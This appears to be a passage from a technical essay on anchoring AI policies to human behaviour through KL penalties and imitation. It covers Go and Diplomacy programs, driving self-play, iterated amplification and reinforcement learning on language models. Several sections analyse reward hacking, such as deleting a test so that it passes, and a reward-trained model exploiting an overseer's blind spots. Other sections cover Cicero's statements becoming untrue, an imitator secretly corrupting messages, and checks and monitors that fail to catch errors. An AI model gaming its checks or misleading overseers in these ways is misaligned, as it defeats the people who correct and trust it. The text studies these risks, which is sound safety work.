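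The most famous was Move 37. AlphaGo calculated a one in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose it, according to a Go player quoted by Google Arts & Culture. If a program always plays such a move, its density ratio for the move is 10,000 and its KL divergence on that decision is 9.2 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 would play the move at most one time in ten.

Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, points out that the search must have given the move a very high value to overcome its low human probability. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, set out a common form of this search, modelled on AlphaGo's. The program simulates many continuations, and each time it follows the move with the highest total of

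value + c × human probability × √(all simulations so far) / (simulations of this move + 1)

The value is the move's average estimated result so far. The rest is a bonus, scaled by c, for moves that people favour and the search has rarely tried.

Suppose there are only two moves and c = 1. People almost always play the first, which has a value of 0.50. They play the second once in 10,000 times. Its value is 0.55, but the program assumes 0.50 until it has tried it. Because the second move has such a low human probability, the program tries only the first for roughly 10,000 simulations. By then the first move's bonus has shrunk below the second's, so the program tries the second move and discovers its higher value. Nearly all the following simulations go to the second move, and after about 20,000 in total it is the more visited of the two. A program that plays its most-visited move then plays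 it every time.

This kind of search approximately maximises expected value minus a KL penalty for leaving the human-trained network. The penalty's weight is proportional to c/√N, where N is the number of simulations, so a longer search moves further from human play.

This was harmless in Go because winning was the only objective. The rules define a win exactly, and the worst a bad move could do was lose the game. AlphaGo could also win without Lee understanding its moves. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player has a strategy that does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

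### A game that depends on other people's habits

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Players reveal their orders simultaneously. A unit can support another player's attack, and it is very hard to win without such help. One common system scores a draw by dividing the square of each player's number of centres by the sum of everyone's squares. Seven equal players would get 14.3% each. In the "no-press" version, players can communicate only through their moves.

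In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play, meaning that it learned from games against copies of itself and saw no human games. DORA was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy, but its results in the seven-player game depended on the other players. A program built from human data did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, while a single DORA did badly against six such programs.

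The researchers took this as evidence that Diplomacy has several stable ways of playing, and that self-play can settle on one that people do not use. DORA's proxy reward was success in games with copies of itself. If the designer wants a program that plays well with people, the true utility is success in games with people, and more self-play can raise the proxy reward without raising the true utility.

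### A penalty for leaving human play

Jacob and colleagues proposed a method called piKL, in which each player is assumed to maximise

expected value − λ × KL(player's policy‖human imitator)

The imitator serves as an anchor, and λ sets how strongly it holds. In no-press Diplomacy, the method works as follows on each turn:

1. A network trained on human games suggests up to 30 likely actions for each player, where an action is a full set of orders.
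2. A value network, also trained on human games, estimates how good each combination of actions would be for each player.
3. The program simulates many rounds of choices. In each round, every player favours actions that people often take and that have done well against the other players' choices so far.
4. The program averages its policies over the rounds and plays from the result.

If the other players' behaviour stays fixed, the best policy is the KL-penalised optimum from the section on rare, very large errors, with λ in place of β. Suppose people support an ally 95% of the time, with an expected score of 20%, and attack the ally 5% of the time, with an expected score of 22%.

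| λ | Support the ally | Attack the ally | Expected score | KL from people (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94% | 6% | 20.1% | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 72% | 28% | 20.6% | 0.28 |
| 0.001 | Almost never | Almost always | 22.0% | 3.0 |

A gain of two percentage points hardly changes the policy at λ = 0.1, but at λ = 0.001 it makes an occasional betrayal almost certain. If the estimate of 22% is wrong because allies retaliate in ways the value network missed, the program with the smaller λ will still betray them almost every time.

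Jacob and colleagues prove that the KL divergence ends up no larger than D/λ, where D is an upper limit on the reward. With scores of at most 1, this bound is 10 nats per turn at λ = 0.1 and 1,000 at λ = 0.001. The bounds add up over a game, much as a quantilizer's caps multiply. In practice, the first step is a tighter limit, because even with λ = 0 the search can choose only among actions that the imitator considers likely.

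### Stronger and easier to predict

Jacob and colleagues first used chess and Go to test whether every gain in strength makes a program less human-like, by adding a short search of 50 simulations to imitators. The table gives the percentage of positions in which the program's top choice was the move the person made. A smaller c means that the imitator's predictions have less influence on the program's choice.

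| People predicted | Imitator alone | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess players rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Chess players rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

Accuracy rose and then fell as the anchor weakened. Some settings that improved accuracy also won more than 90% of games against the imitator alone, probably because good players plan ahead and the imitators don't. The chess imitator trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 was weaker than those players in all but the fastest games, so a little planning made it a better copy. The anchor that gave the highest accuracy was weaker for stronger players, which fits this explanation.

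The Diplomacy experiments measured accuracy on 226 human games and strength in 700 games against six copies of the imitator. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as the imitator and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without an anchor and predicted human orders about 6% better. DORA's accuracy was only 29.1%.

In games among a mixed pool of eight programs, piKL with λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9%, the best unanchored search 31.3% and the imitator 7.9%. The standard errors on the first two are 0.7 points each, so piKL's advantage over unanchored search is plausible but small. Most of the improvement over the imitator came from adding search.

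Accuracy of this kind is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a program matched the imitator's choices except in one position in 1,000, where it did something disastrous. Its accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is about the standard error of the chess and Go figures, so the test could not reliably detect the change.

### Diplodocus

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the anchor during self-play training as well as search. Its program, Diplodocus, models the other players as a mixture of types, some with a large λ who play much like the imitator and some with a small λ who mostly pursue their own score. After the first turn, Diplodocus chooses its own moves with λ = 0.0001.

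They tested two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The organisers paid people by the hour to give them less reason to collude. Two other programs, DORA and BRBot, also took part. BRBot had learned the best response to opponents who play exactly like the imitator. Each program played 50 games.

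| Program | Average score | Rank among 43 players with at least 5 games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High (larger λ in training) | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The margins are one standard error. The researchers say the results do not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. Its advantage over DORA is much larger. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, and all three picked a version of it as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

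The difference from BRBot was clearer in games among programs, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, compared with 18% for BRBot. BRBot trained against an imitator that blunders more than people do, so it could learn to rely on mistakes that real opponents don't make. This is another case of an optimiser exploiting errors in an estimate of human behaviour, although in this case the estimate describes its opponents.

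Starting from human play was not enough either. A program called DNVI began training with networks that imitated people, but nothing in the training kept its play close to human play, and it drifted away as training went on. It scored 15% in the games among programs.

These results support using human data to predict other players, but are much weaker evidence for keeping a program's own behaviour close to human behaviour. With λ = 0.0001, an action that people take once in 10,000 times becomes as likely as one they nearly always take if its expected score is only 0.09 percentage points higher. The anchor mainly shapes Diplodocus's predictions of other players and barely constrains its own choices.

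### Cicero

Full Diplomacy includes private conversations, in which players make plans, promises and threats. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, built a program called Cicero for this version. Its language model learned from about 12.9 million messages in 40,408 human games. Before sending a message, Cicero goes through four steps:

1. It predicts what each player will do, using piKL with an imitator that takes the conversation into account.
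2. It chooses its own action, weighing expected value against human probability with λ = 0.003.
3. It gives the language model this action, together with one it would like the other player to take, and the model writes messages to match.
4. Filters remove messages that seem nonsensical, contradict the plan or would lower Cicero's expected score.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and the researchers suspect this time pressure helped hide Cicero's occasional mistakes. They did not tell opponents beforehand that a particular game included an AI, and no message during the games showed that anyone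 had noticed.

The researchers describe Cicero's dialogue as largely honest and helpful to the player it was talking to. The honesty came from design choices other than the anchor, because people often lie in Diplomacy and an accurate imitator would too. The researchers used a model trained only on exchanges that seemed truthful to label the training messages with the plans behind them. During play, they made Cicero write its messages from the action it actually planned.

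This caused problems when Cicero planned an attack. People seldom announce an attack to its target, so an honest message about one was unlike the language model's training data, and it would also have helped the target. The last filter could remove such messages. Cicero also recalculated its plan after every message it sent or received, so a statement that was true when sent could be false by the end of the turn.

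### Half an hour of human driving

Driving also depends on shared habits. A car trained by self-play might learn to avoid other copies of itself in ways that would confuse people. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much human data it takes to prevent this. They trained an imitator on a small set of human drives, froze it, and used it as an anchor during self-play in a simulator. The reward was +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road, and each policy trained on about 63 years of simulated driving.

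They tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes in which the other road users repeated recorded human movements.

| Training | Human driving data | Collisions at fault | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

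An anchor trained on thirty minutes of data cut collisions by two thirds, but the car left the road more often, so the share of scenes completed safely barely changed (96.8% with the anchor and 96.7% without it). The anchor alone completed only 37% of scenes safely. The policy seems to have learned habits such as keeping a distance and giving way from the anchor, and its driving skill from self-play. Without an anchor, the policy reached similar success when driving among copies of itself, but its KL divergence from the imitator grew throughout training.

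The anchored policy also had milder collisions. The largest change in speed at impact fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second. The paper reports that the share of collisions with a change above 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The 23.3% figure doesn't fit the reported average of 2.1 metres per second for self-play alone. The shares given imply an average of at least 2.6, so they may cover only some of the collisions.

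On the 200 scenes with the most interaction, the anchored policies trained on the most scenes caused collisions in 2.1% to 3.0% of runs, compared with 4.9% for self-play alone. The paper reports a rate of 2.7% for SMART on these scenes, so the policies' earlier lead over SMART had mostly gone, although the paper says they kept it. All the tests were in simulation, and recorded drivers cannot react to what the car does.

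In work by other groups, *SPACeR* (2025) takes its anchor from a large imitation model, and *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses self-play to adapt a driving policy to a new city without recorded drives from that city to copy.

Cornelisse and colleagues also found that the most human-like policy was not the safest. SMART scored 0.755 on a standard measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, compared with about 0.725 for the anchored policies and 0.680 for self-play alone. But it caused more than twice as many collisions as the policy anchored to 30 minutes of data.

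Their penalty is also KL(imitator‖policy), the direction that the previous section showed to be unsafe. It mainly discourages the policy from dropping human actions and barely penalises an occasional manoeuvre that the imitator would never make. piKL uses the reverse, KL(policy‖imitator).

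## Amplification: imitating a person who has help

Search made the programs in the previous section stronger because the rules of the game determine who has won. Many tasks have no such test. Nobody can score a plan for a city's transport network until years later, and one person cannot check every detail beforehand. For such tasks, Christiano proposed iterated amplification, which repeatedly trains a model to imitate a person helped by earlier copies of the model. The method doesn't need a score to maximise, but with each round the model imitates something less like a person working alone.

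### The cycle

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe the method for a model that answers questions:

1. A person receives a question and writes a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of the current model answers the subquestion. The person can then ask more, using what they have learned so far.
3. The person writes a final answer.
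4. Training adjusts the model to give that final answer directly, without the subquestions.
5. The cycle repeats with the improved model as the helper.

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarising the scheme, calls the first three steps amplification and the fourth distillation. It compares them to the training of AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo. In that training, search improved on a network's moves, and the network learned to predict the moves the search chose. Iterated amplification has no game result to learn from, so the only standard is the person's judgement about what to ask and how to combine the answers.

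The model can start out answering at random. At first, the person ignores it and answers the easy questions alone, and the model learns those answers. After that, its help only has to be slightly useful. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, the new model can still improve by learning from them.

Christiano and colleagues save the person's time by training a second model to imitate the person's part of the work, and this model produces most of the training data. There are therefore two imitators, and either can make mistakes.

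### One question through two rounds

Suppose someone asks whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, and the current model doesn't know. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano, 2019) splits the question into three. The model can answer that solubility is measured by how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed amount of water, that a litre dissolves 360 grams of salt, and that it dissolves 2 kilograms of sugar. A person uses these answers to reply that sugar is about six times as soluble. After training on many answers like this, a new model can compare two substances in a single step.

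In the second round, a person has to say which of salt, sugar and baking soda is the most soluble. The person asks the new model to compare salt with sugar, then sugar with baking soda, and answers "sugar". Each comparison replaces the work of a person making three calls to the old model. Without the new model, the answer would take three people and six calls to the old model, but this round needed only one person. The next model learns to give this answer directly too.

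A commenter on *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* calculated that if the starting model is useless and each person consults two copies of the latest model, the model after n rounds imitates an imagined group of 2ⁿ − 1 people. That is 1,023 people after ten rounds and more than a million after twenty.

### Distance without a score

Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and search all favour some of the base model's outputs over others. Amplification instead changes what the model is trained to imitate. Even if each new model imitated its target perfectly, successive models would move further from what an unaided person would say.

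The KL divergence from the original imitator measures this movement but not whether it is harmful. Suppose the original imitator gives the right answer about sugar 1% of the time, and the model after one round gives it 90% of the time. The divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.99) = 4.05 − 0.23 = 3.8 nats

The divergence would also be 3.8 nats if the person had mixed up two subanswers and taught the model that salt is more soluble, provided the original imitator gave that answer 1% of the time too. A KL budget of 1 nat would cap the probability of either answer at 36%, so it would limit the improvement as much as the mistake.

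Without a proxy reward, the method also has no score that can keep rising after the results stop improving. It can still fail because of mistakes by the person, errors in the imitation, or the behaviour of the group as a whole.

### Tasks that a program can split

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, with a short program in place of the person. In one, the model is given a rule that moves each of 64 items to a new position, and has to work out where an item will be after the rule is applied up to 63 times. To find the position after 20 applications, the program uses the model to find the position after 10, then uses it again to find where an item starting there will be after another 10. The other problems include finding the shortest route through a network and working out a variable's value from a chain of definitions.

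| Task | Times the program was consulted |
|---|---|
| Tracing chains of definitions | 6,000 |
| Repeating a rearrangement | 7,000 |
| Adding up values that match a pattern | 10,000 |
| Finding the label of a connected group | 20,000 |
| Finding the shortest route | 24,000 |

Ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers for these tasks. Iterated amplification learned them almost as quickly without any correct answers to the full questions, though it used about twice as much computation per question. It needed so few consultations because learning to split a problem is easier than learning to solve it.

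Errors also accumulated across levels. The model was always a little less accurate than the assisted system it was imitating. The assisted system was slightly less accurate on questions at one level than the model was on questions one level shallower, because it needed several correct subanswers at once. These losses were small enough for the method to succeed on all five tasks. As a simple safeguard, the program returned a question mark when the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive.

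The paper says that the experiments do not show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. It only outlines how somemight compare two transport plans, by asking separately about costs, risks, and which groups of passengers each plan would serve. For a real task, the designer would also have to train the model on a range of questions wide enough to include the subquestions, which was easy to do for the toy tasks.

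Later work tests parts of the idea separately. *EnsemW2S* (2024) trains several weak models on data that people can label, combines their predictions token by token, and uses the result to teach a stronger model. The stronger model improved on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data. This supports the claim that a group's combined output can be useful to imitate, but no person divides the work, so it provides little evidence about whether amplification is safe.

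### Why each round might stay safe

The safety argument is a sketch of a proof by induction. Suppose the current model acts as a careful person would. A careful person who uses copies of it is still careful and has help they can trust, so the combined system should be safe. If the next model imitates that system faithfully, it should be safe too, and the same argument applies to the model after it.

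According to *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, this requires that neither distillation nor amplification loses anything the person values or introduces harmful optimisation. For the method to also become very capable, some people must be able to solve almost any problem given enough time, memory and helpers of about their own ability. The post presents these as assumptions and says they depend on abilities that AI systems did not yet have.

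### A thousand calls

Induction works for a property that either holds or fails. If a model is safe 99.9% of the time, a group of its copies is not necessarily safe 99.9% of the time. If each call has an independent 0.1% chance of a harmful error, the chance of at least one such error in n calls is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Calls | Chance of at least one harmful error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
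| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

Keeping the figure below 1% for 1,000 calls would require an error rate of about one in 100,000 per call.

A harmful error in one call doesn't always make the final answer harmful, because the person who receives it may notice it. Suppose each person consults three helpers, adds a harmful error of their own 0.1% of the time, and misses one in five of the helpers' harmful errors. The errors they miss then add about 3 × 0.2, or 0.6, times the helpers' error rate to their own 0.1%. The rate in the final answer settles at about 0.25%, however many rounds follow. If people miss half of the errors, the multiplier is 1.5, and the rate keeps growing until about 76% of final answers are harmful. Careful checking can therefore stop errors from building up, but someone who delegates to more helpers has to check each of them more reliably.

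### What checking can and cannot repair

One remedy is to ask three copies the same question and take the majority answer, which triples the number of calls. If their errors are independent, at least two of the three fail on about three questions in a million, and the chance of at least one bad result in 1,000 questions falls from 63% to 0.3%.

The gain disappears if the copies fail on the same questions. Copies of one model share its training, so when one gets a question wrong, the others probably will too. If all three copies fail on the same 0.1% of questions, voting leaves the chance of a bad result at 63%. Christiano, who proposed a version of this vote, acknowledged that combining identical agents this way would not help.

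Counting votes also requires answers that match. Three good transport plans may all differ, so someone has to judge which to accept. If the judge makes a harmful mistake 0.1% of the time, the result is no more reliable than a single copy. Christiano also worried that a bad copy much more capable than the other two could steer them towards a choice whose faults they would miss.

Another remedy is a separate model that checks answers. If it caught 90% of harmful errors, the chance of at least one uncaught error in 1,000 calls would fall to about 10%. However, *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap* (2025) reports that reward models and language models used as judges give noisy and inconsistent scores, are often poorly calibrated, and frequently accept wrong answers. It therefore combines many weak checkers to choose among repeated answers. This is best-of-n with the checkers' combined verdict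 as the proxy reward, and any errors the checkers share remain.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a check in which a person helped by the model inspects the model being trained whenever the target of imitation changes. This could catch a fault before the model's copies are used, provided the model helping with the inspection doesn't have the same fault.

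### Strange questions

The error rates above are averages over ordinary questions, but some questions could make a careful person fail every time. A clever argument might persuade someone to sabotage the project, and ten copies of the same person would probably all be persuaded. Amplification also puts people in unusual positions, such as working on one piece of a task without knowing what the task is for, and the imitator may have few examples of how people behave in those positions.

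Christiano's answer was to break questions into pieces too simple to carry such an attack. He thought researchers could test whether 100 million randomly chosen questions contained an attack. Even if none did, researchers using the usual statistical rule could conclude only that the rate was below about three in 100 million, and an attacker doesn't choose questions at random.

Splitting questions into small pieces also makes the group less capable. If no copy is allowed to read a whole French sentence, the group loses much of what a fluent translator knows, and after enough rounds it may only be able to translate by looking up words in a dictionary. Christiano later concluded that this way of splitting questions could not provide security on its own.

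### Yudkowsky's critique

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote a critique of the scheme in March 2018, which MIRI published with Christiano's replies inserted. His first objection is that a system made of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning as a whole. He imagines assistants who each work for one day, start with only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by the evening. He asks how a group of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced way to train neural networks. If none of them can understand it, they would have to follow the steps of a larger program blindly, and their good intentions would not influence what that program did.

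Yudkowsky draws on the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who knows only English but answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Searle used it to argue that the system doesn't understand Chinese because the person doesn't. Yudkowsky argues that the system may understand things the person doesn't, in which case the person has no way to put their own preferences into its answers.

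Christiano replied that systems become harmful through particular kinds of optimisation, and that the aim is to keep those out at every stage. He said he had never argued that safe parts make a safe whole, and agreed that the method would fail if well-meaning assistants together carried out a harmful optimisation, which he accepted could happen. He thought the disagreement was about how far thinking can be divided up, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

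The danger can begin with steps that seem harmless. Suppose one assistant is asked what the user wants and writes a description of the user's values. A second assistant is then asked which action is best according to that description. If the description is slightly wrong, the second assistant is unintentionally optimising a proxy reward.

The shortest-route task in the 2018 experiment uses a harmless search of this kind. At each call, the program receives only a few points on the network. It compares the model's suggested next step with an alternative, sometimes a random one, and keeps whichever seems closer to the destination. Over many rounds, these comparisons find short routes, although no call includes the whole network. The programmers understood the search because they had designed it. paulfchristiano gives a harder example, in which people who have never met calculus must write a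 textbook on general relativity, each working for only one day. The understanding would have to be spread across many people, none of whom could follow the whole theory, and he says this sounds like a hard problem.

Yudkowsky's second objection is that an inexact imitation of a good person may not be as trustworthy as that person. He accepted that a perfect imitation would be, and called this the most interesting idea in the scheme. But tests can only show that a system does what was asked, and may not reveal what else it does. For example, a program might solve a Rubik's cube and also use the computer's memory to send signals to mobile phones. An imitation that is just a little less clever than the original would probably not do this, but one that only has to pass for human in conversation could do anything that people fail to notice.

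He added that imitating people exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, a program that perfectly reproduces a Go master's style is harder to build than one that beats the master. The first imitator might therefore have to be a very powerful and untrusted system.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he didn't rely on it. His imitators could make plenty of mistakes as long as none came from harmful optimisation. He hoped that a more capable overseer, with some view of the model's internal workings, could detect harmful side effects, and that other methods could find the situations in which a model was likely to fail. He thought both tasks were hard, and said he would largely expect his approach to fail if either proved impossible.

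Yudkowsky also estimated how much human data it would take to detect a dishonest imitator. Suppose a large project involves a billion messages that could be corrupted, and the imitator corrupts each with a probability of one in a million. About 1,000 corrupted messages would get through. But the imitator predicts what a real person wrote almost as well as an honest one does, so each check against a person's writing provides only KL(human‖imitator) of evidence, about a millionth of a nat. A million checks would shift the odds against it by a factor of e, about 2.7, and seven million by a factor of about 1,100. In Christiano's scheme as Yudkowsky understood it, each check might need a person to think for a whole day, so seven million would take about 19,000 years of human work.

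Christiano guessed that a cleverer method would need only a small, fixed number of checks for each bad predictor, but gave no proof. By then he was also pessimistic about this plan, which compared a large set of predictors with one another. He was more hopeful about inspecting models directly.

Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme could not produce a safe and powerful AI unless its builders already had one, though he still wanted the work to get more funding. Christiano accepted that the difficulties were real but thought the main ones would affect any other approach too. The experiment published later that year doesn't settle their disagreement, because its designers already knew how to split every task in it.

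### Distilling with a reward

The safety argument is strongest when the new model imitates the assisted person. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments, but they suspected that in many important applications the model would instead be trained to maximise a reward function learned from the assisted person's judgements. *Capability amplification* also describes each round this way, with the next model trained on a reward function learned from the assisted system.

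This brings back the proxy reward. Suppose an assisted person writes a report with a hidden flaw once in 1,000 attempts, and always misses this kind of flaw when reviewing reports. An accurate imitator will also include the flaw about once in 1,000 attempts. A model rewarded for the person's approval is not penalised for including it, and if the flaw makes reports look more convincing, training can make it appear in every one. Yudkowsky expected a system much cleverer than its overseers to find ways of winning their approval that they would not endorse.

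Reinforcement learning handles an overseer's mistakes better than imitation does, but only while those mistakes are random. Christiano notes that if an overseer fails 1% of the time, the failures change the reward by only about 0.01, so the model still has good reason to avoid a very bad action. An imitator may copy the overseer's failures at the rate they occur.

A commenter on *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* considered the imitation version safe and the reward version unsafe, and asked for the two to have separate names. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* uses "imitative amplification" for the version that trains a model to imitate a person who has access to that model.

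## Reinforcement learning for reasoning in current language models

When a model learns from a person's approval, as in the reward version of amplification, the person's mistakes become part of the reward. In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the person with a program that compares each answer with a known solution or runs tests. Reinforcement learning on such tasks has greatly improved language models' reasoning. The resulting models stay close to their base models by several measures, even when training does not penalise distance from them. They also exploit flaws in their tasks more often than before training.

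### Scoring answers in groups

A widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each question, it works as follows:

1. The current model writes a group of answers.
2. A program scores each answer.
3. Each answer receives an advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable, and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable.

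*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how DeepSeek used the method for its R1 model. The score was the accuracy of the final answer plus 0.1 times a score for format. DeepSeek did not score the individual reasoning steps.

Suppose a group has eight answers, and an answer scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

| Answers that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
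|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

The model learns nothing from a group in which every answer passes or every answer fails, and it learns most from an answer that is the only one in its group to pass. This matters for the trick of deleting the test, which one in 10,000 human-like answers uses. About one in 1,250 groups of eight contains the trick, so a run of 100,000 groups would include it about 80 times even if training never made it more common. If the problem is too hard for any honest answer to pass, the trick receives the largest advantage in the table each time it appears.

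### A limit on each update and a tie to the base model

Two parts of the algorithm restrict how far the model moves. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), clipping compares the model with its state just before the update, while the KL penalty compares it with its state before any reinforcement learning.

Clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability once it is a set proportion, such as 20%, above its value when the model wrote the answers. The next update starts from the new probability, so clipping limits how fast the probability changes but not how far it can move over many updates. With a 20% limit, a token could go from a probability of one in 10,000 to 90% in about 50 updates. With a 28% limit, it would take about 37 updates.

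The KL penalty does limit the total, but a common form of it restrains rare tricks less than one might expect. For each sampled answer, it estimates the divergence as

k − log k − 1

where k is the answer's probability under the initial model divided by its probability under the current one. The average of this estimate over the current model's answers is KL(current‖initial), which is the direction a developer wants to limit. But training depends on the slope of the penalty. If a program differentiates the formula with the sampled answers held fixed, the push back towards the initial model is β × (1 − k) for each answer, where β is the weight of the penalty. On average, this is the push that a penalty on KL(initial‖current) would give, and an earlier section showed that this direction can miss actions people never take.

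When an answer has become far more likely than it was, k is close to zero, so the penalty pushes against it with a strength of at most β. With β = 0.04, an advantage of 2.65 pushes about 66 times as hard as that. When an answer has become 100 times less likely, the penalty pushes to restore it with a strength of 99β each time the model samples it. This form of the penalty is therefore much better at stopping a model from losing its old answers than at stopping a rare trick from becoming common.

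### Recipes that drop the KL penalty

Several recent recipes leave out the KL penalty. *TACLer* (2026), a method for training models to reason efficiently, removes it to let the model improve further, on the grounds that training remains stable without it. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for advanced science and mathematics questions, removes it to save memory. The penalty requires a second copy of the model for comparison, and the two copies did not fit in the memory of the two available graphics processors.

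*Learning When to Think* (2026) gives a reason, directly relevant to safety, for not using a KL penalty. The method teaches a model to answer easy questions quickly and to stop reasoning early, which its base model rarely does. A KL penalty would discourage these changes, as it would any useful behaviour that is rare in the base model.

All three recipes keep clipping, but two of them loosen it by letting probabilities rise further in one update than they can fall. The recipes come from research projects of modest size, so they don't show what the largest companies do with their best models.

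*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that removing the KL term made GRPO get worse as training went on, in tests with small models trained from scratch and rewarded only at the end of a task. Because there was no base model, that term compared the model with the recent version that had generated the answers. The result therefore supports limiting each update, which is also the purpose of clipping, but doesn't show that a model must be kept close to a base model.

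### Why reinforcement learning stays close

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that a model drifts less under reinforcement learning, even without a KL penalty, than under supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate worked answers from elsewhere. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a robot model with 7 billion parameters on picking up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. They then tested them on skills the models already had, such as general knowledge and programming for the language model, and opening and closing drawers for the robot.

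The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning achieved between learning a new task and keeping old skills. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old skills nearly intact, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them. The difference was largest in mathematics.

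The amount a model forgot depended closely on the KL divergence KL(base‖trained), measured on the new task alone. In a toy experiment with images of handwritten digits, a simple function of this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the parameters had changed explained at most 58%. For the language models, the function explained 71%.

The difference could arise because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, because it also trains the model on failures, or both. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions to separate these effects.

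| Method | Source of answers | Learns from failures | Movement from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model itself | Yes | Small |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model itself | No | Small |
| SimPO | Outside the model | Yes | Large |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Outside the model | No | Large |

Learning from its own answers kept the model close to the original. A model can only reinforce answers it already produces, so it tends to reach a nearby solution, whereas training on outside answers may move it to a distant one. In the toy experiment, the researchers worked out which correct labels would require the smallest KL divergence, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

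They also prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the closest policy that always passes. If the model can represent every distribution, this policy discards every failing answer and keeps the passing ones in their original proportions, like a quantilizer whose top fraction contains all the passing answers. The proof assumes that the possible policies form a convex set, but those of a neural network may not form one.

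The closest policy that always passes is not necessarily a good one. Take the deleted test again, with a scorer that accepts the deletion as a pass:

| Honest answers that pass in the base model | Deletions after training | KL(trained‖base) |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.02% | 0.7 nats |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 6.8 nats |
| None | 100% | 9.2 nats |

In the last row, a model that always deletes the test is as close to the base model as a model with a perfect score can be. Preferring solutions close to the base model helps when a good one is close, but it cannot separate honest passes from dishonest ones.

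The experiments measured whether models forgot useful skills, not whether they took up harmful habits. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger KL divergence disrupts old skills, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

### A few decisive tokens

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, examines where in an answer the changes occur. The team used Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it that others had trained by reinforcement learning: SimpleRL, which used GRPO with fairly tight limits, and DAPO, which used looser clipping and no KL penalty. The trained models answered problems from the AIME 2024 competition, and at each token the team compared the probabilities that the trained and base models gave to every possible next token.

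They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and is at most log 2, or about 0.69. It was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. A version trained by supervised fine-tuning changed at many more positions. The largest changes tended to be near the start of an answer, where the model chooses an approach, with a smaller rise near the end.

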